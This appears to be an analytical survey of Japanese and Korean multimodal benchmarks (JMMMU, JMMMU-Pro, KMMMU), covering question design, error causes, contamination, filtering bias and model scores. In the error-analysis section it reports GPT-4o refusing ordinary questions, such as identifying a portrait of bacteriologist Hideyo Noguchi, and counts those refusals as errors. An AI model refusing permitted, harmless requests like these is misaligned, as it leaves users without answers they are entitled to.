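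Sugiura and colleagues later found that Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B, a model specialised in Japanese, beat multilingual models of similar size on all three cultural tests in their collection. Two of those tests have fewer than 100 questions each, but the finding is more convincing because it agrees with the JMMMU results.

Open-weight models fell furthest behind GPT-4o in heritage. The best of them, EvoVLM JP v2, scored 40.0%, which is 30.7 points lower. In each of the other three new subjects, at least one open-weight model came within 17 points of GPT-4o.

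### What GPT-4o got wrong on the new questions

Onohara and colleagues read GPT-4o's errors on the new questions and sorted them by cause. Missing knowledge accounted for 53.8%, failure to recognise the image for 30.8%, refusal to answer for 10.6% and misunderstanding the question for 4.8%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 104 errors, which would give the largest figure a margin of error of about 10 points. In the earlier analysis of GPT-4V on MMMU, missing knowledge accounted for only 29% of the errors.

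In a typical case of missing knowledge, GPT-4o recognised Shuri Castle in Okinawa but failed to give the related fact that the question asked for. It also named some works of art correctly but gave the wrong period.

The example of failed recognition shows an image of Sado Island, and the question is which animal the island is famous for. The correct answer is the crested ibis, but GPT-4o mistook the island for Ishigaki, far to the south, and chose the Iriomote wildcat. Onohara and colleagues say the wildcat would have been the right answer for Ishigaki. It actually lives only on the neighbouring island of Iriomote, so the reply also contains a knowledge error.

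A model can also detect the outline of an island correctly but lack the information to identify it, so some of the 30.8% of errors should be counted as missing knowledge. If all of them were, missing knowledge of Japan would account for about 85% of the errors.

Refusals were most common in the two history subjects. For example, GPT-4o declined to identify a portrait of Hideyo Noguchi, a bacteriologist whose face was on Japan's 1,000-yen note for two decades. Refusals count as errors, although they don't show whether the model knew the answer. GPT-4o failed a third of the new questions, and refusals accounted for about 3.5 percentage points of that. It would have scored about 70% if it had answered the refused questions correctly.

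### How much the new questions measure knowledge of Japan

On the new questions, GPT-4o scored 10.5 points above chance without the pictures (35.5%) and 41.7 points above chance with them, so the text alone accounted for about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. On the translated questions in Japanese, the text alone accounted for more than half (15.7 of 27.2 points). The effort to write questions without hints seems to have worked, though not completely. World history was the easiest of the new subjects to answer without the picture, at 42.0%, while the three Japanese subjects ranged from 32.0% to 35.3%.

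World history also raises the overall score. All three proprietary models did best in it, and without it, their scores on the new questions fall by 3–5 points. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude barely changes, growing from 15.7 to 16.5 points.

The remaining questions mostly test whether a model recognises famous Japanese things and knows facts about them. This is a small part of what people mean by cultural understanding. A model could name every castle and still misjudge how to address a client in a letter. The new questions also require almost no institutional knowledge.

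Another gap in the design is that nobody asked the new questions in English. A model might know about Sado's ibises from English texts and fail to retrieve the fact when the question is in Japanese, or the reverse. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, made this comparison with text-only questions in 13 languages, including Japanese. They gave about 80 models general and culture-specific questions, each in English and in the local language. Since the two sets differ in difficulty, they fitted a statistical model in which the probability of a correct answer is

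P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of the question, and θ is the model's ability in one language on one kind of question. The local language's advantage in giving access to knowledge is then

(θ_local − θ_English) on culture-specific questions − (θ_local − θ_English) on general questions

The second bracket measures how well the model handles the language, and subtracting it leaves the advantage specific to local knowledge. This advantage was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Across Japanese, Arabic, Chinese and French, the differences averaged −0.54 on general questions and +0.22 on culture-specific ones. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly in English, these figures imply a chance of about 47% in the local language for a general question and about 65% for a culture-specific one.

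This suggests that asking about Japan in Japanese did not greatly lower the models' scores in JMMMU, and that their low scores came mainly from missing knowledge. However, the method may exaggerate the advantage. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the culture-specific ones from the local language into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder, it lowers the local-language score on general questions and the English score on culture-specific ones, and both effects increase the measured advantage. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers remove poor translations of the culture-specific questions, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

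### Whether a translated test is enough

Onohara and colleagues warn that a benchmark made only of translations could overestimate how well a model works in another language. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested a similar claim on text-only questions. They used 29 models to compare translations of MMLU with tests written locally in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. For each pair of tests, they used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the two rankings of the models agreed. Kendall's τ is roughly the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

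Agreement was high (0.89) for a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams. It was also high (0.82) for Danish citizenship and residence tests, although about 95% of their questions depend on local knowledge. It was much lower (0.51) for a set of questions about Swedish people and events. By the same measure, agreement between the 19 models' rankings on the two halves of JMMMU is about 0.68.

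Translated and local scores are bound to agree somewhat, because large models beat small ones on almost everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score still helped predict the local score after accounting for a model's size and its reading ability in the language. It clearly did for four of the seven pairs, and the evidence was weaker for two. It added nothing significant for the questions about Sweden, possibly in part because that was the only test with open answers.

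A translated test can therefore be a reasonable guide to which models are strong, even in a country whose culture it doesn't cover. It is less reliable for choosing between strong models. On JMMMU's translated questions, asked in Japanese, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Gemini 1.5 Pro by 6.4 points, but Gemini led by 9.3 points on the new questions.

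## JMMMU-Pro: the whole question inside one image

In December 2025, four of JMMMU's authors at the University of Tokyo released *JMMMU-Pro*, the Japanese equivalent of MMMU-Pro's vision-only setting. It turns each of JMMMU's 1,320 questions into a single picture.

### Drawing the questions with an image generator

MMMU-Pro's annotators made their pictures by hand, but the Tokyo team used Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, for most of this work. They gave it the figure, the question and the options, and told it to keep the figure and every character of the text unchanged and not to work out the answer. They varied the background, colour, font, margins and shape of the picture, and asked for it to look like either a phone photo or a screenshot. The backgrounds include exam sheets, whiteboards, blackboards, a TV quiz show and a Nintendo Switch.

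The team then compared every picture with the original question, and 71% passed the first round. The other 380 or so mostly had an unrelated picture in place of the figure, unreadable text, missing or wrong words, or an unnatural look. The team regenerated these, sometimes with a slightly different prompt, until they passed.

The team made the images for 67 questions by hand because the generator had too much trouble with them. Of these, 36 had figures with small or hard-to-draw text, 16 had long question text, and eight came from fields with difficult notation, such as chemical formulas and sheet music. The generator's policies blocked another five, and the remaining two had extremely long or narrow figures.

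This method saves labour, but the generator redraws the figure instead of preserving it as a screenshot would, which can introduce errors. A reviewer would notice the wrong castle but could miss a changed digit in a table. The team gives no estimate of how many such changes reviewers missed.

The team also released a corrected JMMMU, called JMMMU-verified-2025-12, to compare the two formats fairly. They fixed two questions, converted the open-ended questions to multiple choice with wrong options suggested by GPT-5, and repaired the scoring program, which sometimes extracted the wrong letter when a reasoning model listed all the options in its reply. Scores on this version are therefore not strictly comparable with those from 2024.

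### Closed and open-weight models

The table gives accuracy in percent. The new questions are JMMMU's culture-specific part, and the translated ones are its culture-agnostic part.

| Model | New, JMMMU | New, JMMMU-Pro | Translated, JMMMU | Translated, JMMMU-Pro | All, JMMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.5 | 88.3 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
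| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 62.8 | 54.7 | 61.1 | 57.4 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.8 | 47.5 | 50.4 | 47.1 | 47.3 |
| Sarashina2.2-V-3B | 61.5 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 33.6 | 42.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 53.3 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Heron-NVILA-Lite-15B | 59.2 | 26.7 | 42.6 | 27.2 | 27.0 |
| Pangea-7B | 47.2 | 21.7 | 29.4 | 24.9 | 23.4 |
| Random choice | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.0 |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the best score of the 12 open-weight models in the December paper, 47.3%. Nine of the 12 scored below 32%, not far from chance. Pangea-7B scored below chance, probably because replies without a recognisable answer now count as wrong. A Japanese version of *JMMMU-Pro* from March 2026 added the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which reached 56.1%.

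The Tokyo team describes this as a serious gap between closed and open-weight models. Model size and reasoning could explain much of it. The open-weight models had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 15 billion or fewer, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning effort set to high.

A chance-level score on JMMMU-Pro also doesn't mean a model lacks the knowledge to answer the questions. Heron-NVILA-Lite-15B, a Japanese model, answered 59.2% of the new questions correctly when it received the text separately from the image, and 26.7% when both were in one image.

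### Japanese subjects became the easier half

Gemini 3 Pro made about 30 errors on the 600 new questions in JMMMU-Pro and 141 on the 720 translated questions, which are mostly about science, engineering, medicine and business. GPT-5.2 also scored 9 points higher on the new questions than on the translated ones. These results may be surprising, because the test was designed to expose gaps in models' knowledge of Japan.

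World history, the least Japanese of the new subjects, can't explain the result. Even if all of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on the new questions were in the three Japanese subjects, it would have scored 420 out of 450 on them, or 93.3%. Under the same assumption, GPT-5.2 would have scored 84.4%, still above its 79.2% on the translated questions.

However, models already scored higher on the new questions in 2024, when Onohara and colleagues measured a lead of 15 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On JMMMU, the lead has since shrunk to 9.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro and to 1.9 for GPT-5.2, the latter within the noise. Reasoning probably helped more on the translated questions, because they more often need calculations, and the 2024 prompt asked for direct answers. The scores themselves have changed more than the lead. Gemini 3 Pro has only 5 points left to gain on the new questions, and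 a few of those may be due to errors in the answer key, so this half can no longer measure much progress by the best models.

The single-picture format widened the gap again. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.0 points lower and GPT-5.2 4.4 points lower on the translated questions, while neither scored lower on the new ones. A castle is still recognisable in a small or slightly altered photograph, but a question about a table can't be answered if one of the required numbers is blurred. If the generator changed some digits, part of this drop comes from errors in the test rather than from the models.

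### Knowledge, famous images and contamination

Wider knowledge is the most obvious explanation for the high scores on Japanese subjects. Missing knowledge caused more than half of GPT-4o's errors on the new questions in 2024, so a model that knows more about Japan should improve a lot. Results from other tests support this, as Gemini 3 Pro scored above 90% on each of the seven Japanese benchmarks that Sugiura and colleagues corrected. Knowledge errors still stood out on CVQA-JA, which includes questions about everyday culture and anime, but the test has only 200 questions, so this finding rests on fewer than 20 errors.

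The type of question matters too. Many of the new questions only require the model to recognize something and recall one fact, while a translated engineering question may take several steps after the model has read the diagram, and it can make a mistake at any of them. The translated questions also inherited some of MMMU's faults, and the team corrected only one of them.

Since most of the pictures come from Wikimedia Commons, many models have probably seen them in training. Sugiura, Sasagawa and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Jagle*, which describes a set of 9.2 million Japanese training examples. They compared its images with those of several benchmarks using perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. They found 136 of JMMMU's images in Jagle, almost all through Japanese Wikipedia. Most of the matches across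 the benchmarks were historical portraits and traditional paintings.

Sugiura and colleagues call the overlap negligible because matches with all the benchmarks make up less than 0.002% of Jagle. But the matches cover 12% of JMMMU's 1,118 images, which is the more relevant figure for judging JMMMU. The method would also miss a different photograph of the same castle, from which a model could learn just as much.

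In their experiment, the overlap made little difference. A 2.2-billion-parameter model scored 35.7% on JMMMU after training on an English dataset and 37.7% after training on Jagle, a gain within the margin of error. If it had learned to answer one question about each of the 136 images, its score would have risen by more than 6 points. This is only weak reassurance about Gemini 3 Pro, because larger models can memorize far more of their training data.

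When a question asks for a painting's name, a model would normally have learned the answer from a captioned image in training, so having seen one isn't necessarily cheating. Training on JMMMU's questions and answers, which have been public since 2024, is a more serious form of contamination. The pictures in JMMMU-Pro are new, but a model that had memorised a question could still read it in the picture and recall the answer.

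The questions in the two versions differ only in format, so the paper can test only the effect of format. Researchers could separate general knowledge from memory of particular images by using new photographs of the same buildings and adding questions about less famous buildings. A test with the image withheld would also help, but the paper doesn't report one for Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2.

### Reading the Japanese text

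The Tokyo team suspected that many models failed because they couldn't read the Japanese text in the pictures. The team asked them to copy out the question and options, and scored the copies with MMMU-Pro's edit-distance formula. The correlation between this OCR accuracy and accuracy on JMMMU-Pro was 0.593.

A correlation of this size means OCR accuracy accounts for about 35% of the variation in scores. The estimate is very uncertain because the comparison covers about 12 models, and a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from roughly 0.03 to 0.87. Larger, better-trained models also tend to be better at both tasks, so some of the correlation may have nothing to do with reading.

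Heron-NVILA-Lite-15B and Sarashina2.2-V-3B are a more informative comparison. They copied text about equally well and had similar scores on JMMMU (50.2% and 48.0%), but on JMMMU-Pro they scored 27.0% and 42.9%. Reading and knowledge therefore don't explain most of Heron's problem. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, its score fell to 5.3%, far below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. It may have had little training on questions that appear inside a picture.

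The paper also shows two questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in JMMMU but not in JMMMU-Pro. One asks which technique was used in a Buddhist painting of a figure riding an elephant. The answer is *kirikane*, decoration with cut gold leaf. In the JMMMU-Pro version, the model replied that it saw no sign of gold leaf and chose a type of portrait instead. The paper calls this a perceptual error, but the generator had redrawn the painting as part of a low-resolution picture, so the gold detail may have been hard for anyone to see.

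The other question is about two screening tests for cervical lesions, where a patient counts as positive if either test is positive. The task is to find the positive likelihood ratio, which is the rate of positive results among patients with lesions divided by the rate among those without. The table gives 90 positives out of 100 patients with lesions and 255 out of 500 without, so the ratio is

0.90 / 0.51 = 1.76

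In the single-picture version, Qwen3-VL-8B counted the 90 correctly but used only 10 of the 255 false positives and the wrong formula, and got 22.95. The team classifies this as a reasoning error. Both cases show that a model can read a question's text well enough and still fail it, but two hand-picked examples can't show how common this is.

### A small model with knowledge of Japan

Sarashina2.2-V-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, scored 54.0% on the new questions in JMMMU-Pro, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which is roughly ten times larger. On the translated questions it scored 33.6%. After correction for guessing, its scores are about 38% and 8%. Training that focuses on Japanese can apparently give a small model a good deal of heritage knowledge without making it good at science or engineering.

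The 54.0% depends heavily on the prompt. The team ran each open-weight model with a direct prompt and a step-by-step prompt, and reported the run with the better overall score. With the direct prompt, Sarashina2.2-V-3B scored 40.2% on the new questions, below Qwen3-VL-8B's 47.0%. Its JMMMU results are better evidence of its knowledge, because it scored 61.5% and 59.0% on the new questions there, ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B with both prompts.

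Step-by-step prompts helped 7 of the 12 open-weight models on JMMMU-Pro but only 3 on JMMMU. Writing out the steps may help by making a model state the question before answering it. However, telling models to copy out the question first had barely helped on MMMU-Pro, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Could Google's generator favour Google's model?

Nano Banana Pro belongs to the same Gemini 3 Pro family as the highest-scoring model. If the two share parts or training data, Nano Banana Pro might draw figures and text that are easy for that model to read. It couldn't have made the questions themselves easier, because their wording and answers already existed.

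If the image generator gave Gemini 3 Pro a large advantage, Gemini should have lost fewer points than GPT-5.2 when the questions became pictures, but it lost slightly more (2.7 against 1.1). That difference is small enough to be noise, so a modest advantage is still possible. Gemini's lead was also larger on JMMMU, which didn't use the generator. A more direct test would be to draw the same questions with another company's generator or photograph them manually.

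### Scores of models released in 2026

Published JMMMU scores from 2026 are mostly for small open-weight models. LLM-jp, a Japanese project that builds open models, tested several on 1,270 of the questions. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.6% and Google's Gemma-4-12B scored 63.8%. Both scored higher than the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which got 61.9% on the full corrected test, but at least 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which got 89.8%. No comparable scores seem to be available for the leading closed models of 2026.

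LLM-jp's own model, LLM-jp-4-VL-9B, scored only 47.5%, although its training data included Jagle. On MECHA-ja, a test of Japanese culture and everyday knowledge, it scored 69.7%, slightly above Qwen3.5-9B's 68.4%. Like Sarashina, it seems much stronger on knowledge of Japan than on the academic subjects that make up more than half of JMMMU.

Morishige (2026), an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, found much lower scores for other recent models. *Compared Nemotron 3 Nano Omni / Gemma 4 / Cosmos-Reason2* reports 45.8%, 43.8% and 47.0% for the three models in its title. All three did well in world history (68–76%) and badly in music and mechanical engineering, so better results in history aren't limited to the largest models.

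The Gemma 4 model in this comparison has 26 billion parameters but scored 20 points below the 12-billion-parameter version that LLM-jp tested. Morishige ran the larger model with compressed weights and a limit of 8,192 tokens (pieces of text) for the prompt and reply combined, while LLM-jp allowed replies of up to 64,000 tokens so that long reasoning would not be cut off. On the energy and power questions, the larger model answered only 2 of 30 correctly, well below chance, which suggests that the program often failed to find a valid answer in its replies.

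## KMMMU: a test built from Korean exam questions that models failed

All 3,466 questions in KMMMU, which Lee and colleagues released in 2026, come from exams written in Korea for people in Korea, whereas more than half of the Japanese test is translated from MMMU. Lee and colleagues also selected questions differently. They collected 68,214 and kept only those that four vision-language models had failed. This makes KMMMU useful for finding weaknesses, but a poor guide to how well a model would do on the exams.

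### Four kinds of exam

KMMMU includes ten years of questions from the Public Service Aptitude Test, an exam for civil service candidates that covers verbal logic, data interpretation and situational judgement. It also includes fifteen years of questions from the National Technical Qualifications, 252 certification exams for jobs such as electrical engineer and fire safety manager. Lee and colleagues added ten years of olympiad problems, mainly in mathematics and science, for students from middle school to university. They also used three years of National Competency Standards exams, which public-sector organisations use in hiring to test skills such as communication and numeracy.

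MinerU-2.5, a program that turns PDF pages into text and cropped images, digitised the exam papers. It often garbled formulas, so five native Korean speakers compared its output with the original pages. They corrected the formulas, checked that each question had the right image and discarded questions with illegible images.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the questions by subject, image type and answer format. Lee and colleagues checked about 300 labelled questions by hand and merged the subjects into nine disciplines. Engineering (1,229 questions) and natural sciences (822) make up 59% of the test. The other seven disciplines are computer science and IT (324), business and public administration (304), social sciences (254), mathematics and statistics (227), general and interdisciplinary (123), law and ethics (104), and arts and design (79). A separate label marks 300 questions that require knowledge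 specific to Korea.

Lee and colleagues grouped the pictures into nine broad types by merging finer ones, such as circuit diagrams, structural drawings, tables, charts, maps, symbols, photographs and images of document text. About 69% of the questions have text inside the image.

About 82% of the questions have one correct option, 10% have several, and 8% are open-ended. If the single-answer questions all had four options, blind guessing would score about 20% on the whole test.

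### How four models cut the collection to a twentieth

Lee and colleagues gave the questions, with their images, to four models in turn. They removed every question that a model answered correctly and passed the rest to the next model.

| Model | Questions received | Questions removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 68,214 | 18,309 | 26.8% |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 49,905 | 8,390 | 16.8% |
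| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41,515 | 18,368 | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23,147 | 19,681 | 85.0% |

The models that filtered KMMMU were given the images, unlike those that filtered MMMU-Pro. A single correct answer, even a lucky guess, was enough to remove a question.

Phi-3.5-Vision probably got most of its correct answers by luck. Its accuracy of 26.8% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and correcting for guessing lowers it to about 2%. Park and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Generative AI with Korean Educational Standards*, also found this model weak in Korean. It scored 39.3% on MMMU but only 10.9% on their collection of Korean educational exams. The first stage therefore removed a nearly random quarter of the questions and did little to make the test harder.

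InternVL's 16.8% is stranger, because random guessing on four-option questions should score about 25%. Perhaps many of its replies contained no recognisable answer. Or both models may have favoured the same option when guessing, in which case removing the questions Phi answered correctly would have removed many where that option was right.

The two Gemini models did most of the real selection. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 85% of the questions that the other three had failed.

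### Why a KMMMU score is not an exam mark

Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably have done at least as well on the 45,067 questions removed using the earlier models, since those were easier on average, so it could have scored 85% or more on the whole collection. Its score on KMMMU is zero by construction, but it would probably answer some questions correctly on a second attempt because its answers vary between runs.

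The same applies, less strongly, to other models. A model that scores 42% on KMMMU correctly answered 42% of the hardest twentieth of the collection, with difficulty measured using four other models. It may do well enough on the remaining questions to pass many of the exams.

Models have scored much higher on an unfiltered Korean exam. In November 2026, a university student gave several models the new college entrance exam soon after its publication, typing in the text and attaching the pictures. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in the ZDNet Korea article *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon both scored 450 out of 450. The test was unofficial and the models are newer than those in the KMMMU paper, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of filtering. But it does show that treating a low KMMMU score as typical of Korean exams would be misleading.

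Lee and colleagues checked whether filtering had changed the mix of questions. They placed the questions on a three-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and found that KMMMU had nearly the same distribution as the full collection. This suggests the test still covers similar material, but it doesn't make the questions representative in difficulty. Lee and colleagues warn that KMMMU is not a random sample of Korean exam questions.

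### How filtering concentrates faulty keys

Like B-Clean, this filter tends to keep questions with wrong keys, since correct solutions don't match them. Suppose that 1% of the collection, or 682 questions, had wrong keys. If all of these survived, they would make up

682 / 3,466 = 0.197

or about a fifth of KMMMU. More generally, if f is the share of faulty questions in the collection and s is the share of those that survive, the faulty share of the final test is

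f × s / 0.051

where 0.051 is the share of all questions that survived.

In practice, some faulty questions would drop out because a model happened to choose the key's wrong answer. Suppose that Phi and InternVL matched the wrong keys as often as the correct ones, and that the two Gemini models never matched the wrong keys. Then s would be 61%, and about 415 faulty questions would remain, or 12% of KMMMU. Even if only one question in 400 had been faulty at the start, about 3% of KMMMU would be faulty.

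Nobody has measured the real error rate. The answer keys come from the exams themselves, and candidates whose jobs depend on the results have a reason to challenge mistakes. The five reviewers should have caught most scanning errors. However, their instructions were to check formulas and images, not to solve each question, so they could easily have missed a wrong key or an ambiguous question. Some of the technical exams are 15 years old, and a key that was correct then may be out of date if a regulation has changed.

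There is some evidence of errors in questions from the same kind of source. Hong, Kim and colleagues, in *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro*, removed critical errors from the technical qualification questions in KMMLU, the text-only Korean benchmark. KMMLU's questions were collected separately, so KMMMU may not contain the same errors. Yuan and colleagues also found a high rate of defects among questions that every model failed, which suggests that a test built from failures needs an unusually careful check of its answer keys.

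### Results on the full test

The table gives accuracy in percent on KMMMU and on KMMMU-Adv, a harder subset of 627 questions. Qwen3-VL comes in Thinking versions, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct versions, which don't. Lee and colleagues tested the closed models only on KMMMU-Adv.

| Model | KMMMU | KMMMU-Adv |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 45.1 |
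| GPT-5 | – | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 42.1 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 39.4 | 15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 37.8 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 35.7 | 12.9 |
| VARCO-VISION-2.0-14B | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 24.6 | 12.0 |
| HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Vision-3B | 18.1 | 12.2 |

The best open-weight model in the study, Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, scored 42.05% on the full test. The best Korean-focused model, VARCO-VISION-2.0-14B, scored 27.55%. Lee and colleagues conclude that specialising in Korean is not enough for expert-level questions. That seems right, but the comparison is weak evidence on whether Korean training helps, because VARCO is much smaller than the leading models. It scored between the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL, roughly as one would expect from its size.

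LG AI Research (2026) reports newer results in its *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report*. EXAONE 4.5 is the company's first open-weight vision-language model. The report also gives MMMU and MMMU-Pro scores, all in percent.

| Model | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | KMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.3 | 75.0 | 51.7 |
| EXAONE 4.5 33B | 78.7 | 68.6 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0 | 67.3 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 80.6 | 69.3 | 42.1 |
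| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 78.1 | 68.1 | 37.8 |

Qwen3.5-27B scores almost 10 points higher than Qwen3-VL-235B, although it has about a ninth as many parameters. The 42.05% reported in the KMMMU paper was therefore no longer the best open-weight result by April 2026. The three models between 42.1% and 42.7% are effectively tied because scores in this range have a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

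The five models are within about 4 points of each other on MMMU but spread over 14 points on KMMMU, so the Korean test separates them better. All of them score at least 30 points lower on KMMMU. That whole gap can't be attributed to Korean, because KMMMU, unlike MMMU, was filtered down to questions that strong models had failed.

EXAONE 4.5 is 0.6 points ahead of Qwen3-VL-32B on MMMU but 4.9 points ahead on KMMMU. The two models are about the same size, so LG's Korean training data may have helped. That data included Korean academic problems turned into images, which resemble KMMMU's questions much more than ordinary Korean text does.

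The leading closed models of late 2026 don't seem to have any published KMMMU scores. They would probably beat Gemini 3 Pro, as they do on MMMU-Pro.

### The harder subset

Lee and colleagues selected the 627 questions in KMMMU-Adv by filtering for model failures again. They describe the subset as a stress test relative to the baseline models, not a neutral measure of difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.42% on it, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

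The ranking of the open-weight models looks almost reversed. VARCO-VISION-2.0-14B came first with 19.6%, and Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, the best of them on the full test, came last with 7.7%. Gemma-3-4B also scored higher than the larger Gemma-3-12B, at 16.1% to 12.0%.

Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking averaged 7.66% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.44 points. These figures fit one run with no correct answers and two with about 11–12% each, and the results in all nine disciplines fit the same pattern. Lee and colleagues most likely used the zero-scoring run to help select the subset. If they kept only questions which that run got wrong, it would score zero however good the model was. The other two runs would score higher because some of the mistakes in that run were bad luck.

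The selection must also have involved something else, because a run with 42% accuracy gets about 2,000 questions wrong and the subset has only 627. Still, the result shows that Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking scored low partly because of how the questions were selected. The gap of about 45 points between it and Gemini 3 Pro on KMMMU-Adv therefore exaggerates the difference in ability.

Selecting questions that models failed could have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score too, since two older Gemini models filtered the full test and models from the same family may share weaknesses. That makes its lead over GPT-5 more impressive.

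The paper's abstract gives scores of 42.05% for open-weight models and 52.42% for closed ones, but these come from different sets of questions, so the gap of about 10 points is not a direct comparison. GPT-5 mini, scored on both sets, got 42.6% on the full test in LG's report and 21.3% on the subset in Lee and colleagues' own test. Some of that difference may come from settings, since LG set the model's reasoning effort to high.

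### Answers from the text or from memory

When Lee and colleagues removed the images, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini lost more than half of their accuracy. Their scores with images match their scores on KMMMU-Adv, so the test evidently used that subset. Without images, Gemini scored about what guessing would produce. GPT-5 mini scored lower, perhaps because it often declined to answer without a picture. If so, its score understates how well it can answer from the text alone.

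Lee and colleagues read the 60 correct replies that GPT-5 mini gave without an image. Some questions stated most of the conditions in their text. For others, the model could rule out options or reconstruct a standard diagram from the numbers. A question can therefore pass all the filters without needing its image.

They also looked for signs of memorisation by giving three models the image and the first 35% of a question and asking them to continue it. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro refused in at least 79% of cases for every exam source, so the test reveals little about whether they had memorised the questions. Gemini 3 Flash tried more often, but a second model gave its continuations an average accuracy score of no more than 19 out of 100. Adding the exam's name and year didn't consistently help.

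This makes word-for-word memorisation less likely, but a model can remember an answer without reciting the question. The filter also gives some protection, because it removed any question whose answer one of the four filtering models had memorised correctly.

### Checking the scoring model against people

Gemini 2.5 Flash also marks the answers by comparing each model's final answer with the answer key. The tested models have to put their final answer in a box. To check this method, three annotators reviewed 600 replies, 100 from each of six models.

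The scoring model agreed with the annotators at a rate of 0.921 when given only the extracted answer and 0.742 when given the full response. The simple averages of the rates reported for the six models are slightly higher, at 0.938 and 0.758. The annotators agreed with each other at a rate of 0.95, so scoring from the extracted answer comes close to human marking.

Almost all the disagreement on full responses came from two Thinking models. For the 30-billion-parameter model, agreement was 0.880 on extracted answers but only 0.326 on full responses. These models often wrote long, partly correct solutions without stating a final answer. The scoring model may have given credit for the partial work, while the annotators recorded no answer.

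Marking only the extracted answer avoids most of this problem, but some errors remain. For example, the scoring model may mark an answer wrong because it gives the text of the correct option instead of its number. Agreement on extracted answers ranged from 0.880 to 0.980 across models, so marking errors could account for a gap of a few points between two of them.

### What longer reasoning improved

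The Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL scored 2.1 points higher than the Instruct versions at 32 billion parameters, 2.6 at 235 billion and 6.0 at 30 billion. Lee and colleagues found that the largest gains in the 32-billion pair were on questions with several correct options or open answers. The Instruct version sometimes solved every part of a question but reported only some of the results, while the Thinking version was better at including them all. Scores by image type were about the same for both, which suggests that longer reasoning didn't help the model read the pictures.

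Lee and colleagues then examined 75 questions that the Instruct version got right and the Thinking version got wrong, 25 each from engineering, natural sciences, and mathematics and statistics. In 18 of the 25 mathematics cases, the Thinking version had a plausible solution but stopped before giving a complete answer. If a length limit caused this, allowing longer replies could raise the score even if the model got no better at mathematics.

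In engineering and natural sciences, the Thinking version more often misread the problem early and then reasoned consistently from the mistake. One item shows a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine to make a system fail. At an AND gate, the failure happens only if all the inputs fail, while at an OR gate one is enough. Both versions misread the diagram at first. The Instruct version then corrected its reading of the top gate to an AND gate, but the Thinking version kept treating it as an OR gate and reached the wrong answer.

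Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models assemble complete answers more than it helps them recall knowledge. The evidence fits this, though the close comparison covers only one pair of models. The result may also be partly due to filtering with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had already removed most of the questions a strong model could work out. The remaining questions are more likely to depend on a fact the model lacks or to have a faulty answer key, and more reasoning wouldn't help with either.

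### Naming a drawing convention

On the 79 arts and design questions, Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct scored about 25%, no better than guessing among four options. Many of these questions require the exact technical name of something in a drawing. For example, a test-taker must distinguish a partial projection, which shows only the necessary part of an object, from a local projection, which shows a single feature such as a hole or groove. Lee and colleagues found that models often identified the relevant lines but chose the name of a similar convention.

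In another item, the model described the layout of an architectural plan reasonably well but classified it as a cross-shaped plan. It supported this answer by comparing the building to a villa.

Lee and colleagues argue that the models can see the conventions but can't match them to the right terms. That is plausible, and GPT-4V failed in a similar way on MMMU when it didn't recognise what the double circles in an automaton mean. But two similar projections may differ in one small detail, and a model that missed it could write much the same reply. Asking the models to describe the decisive line without naming the convention would help to show whether they missed the line or couldn't match it to the right term.

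### Finding the rules in a language puzzle

Many failures in the general discipline are on puzzles from the Korea Linguistics Olympiad. These puzzles give a few examples from a language or writing system, and the solver has to work out the rules and apply them to new cases. One item pairs diagrams with expressions in Shanghainese, the variety of Chinese spoken in Shanghai. Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct wrote a long analysis and found some local patterns, but it never worked out the whole system and began to invent rules.

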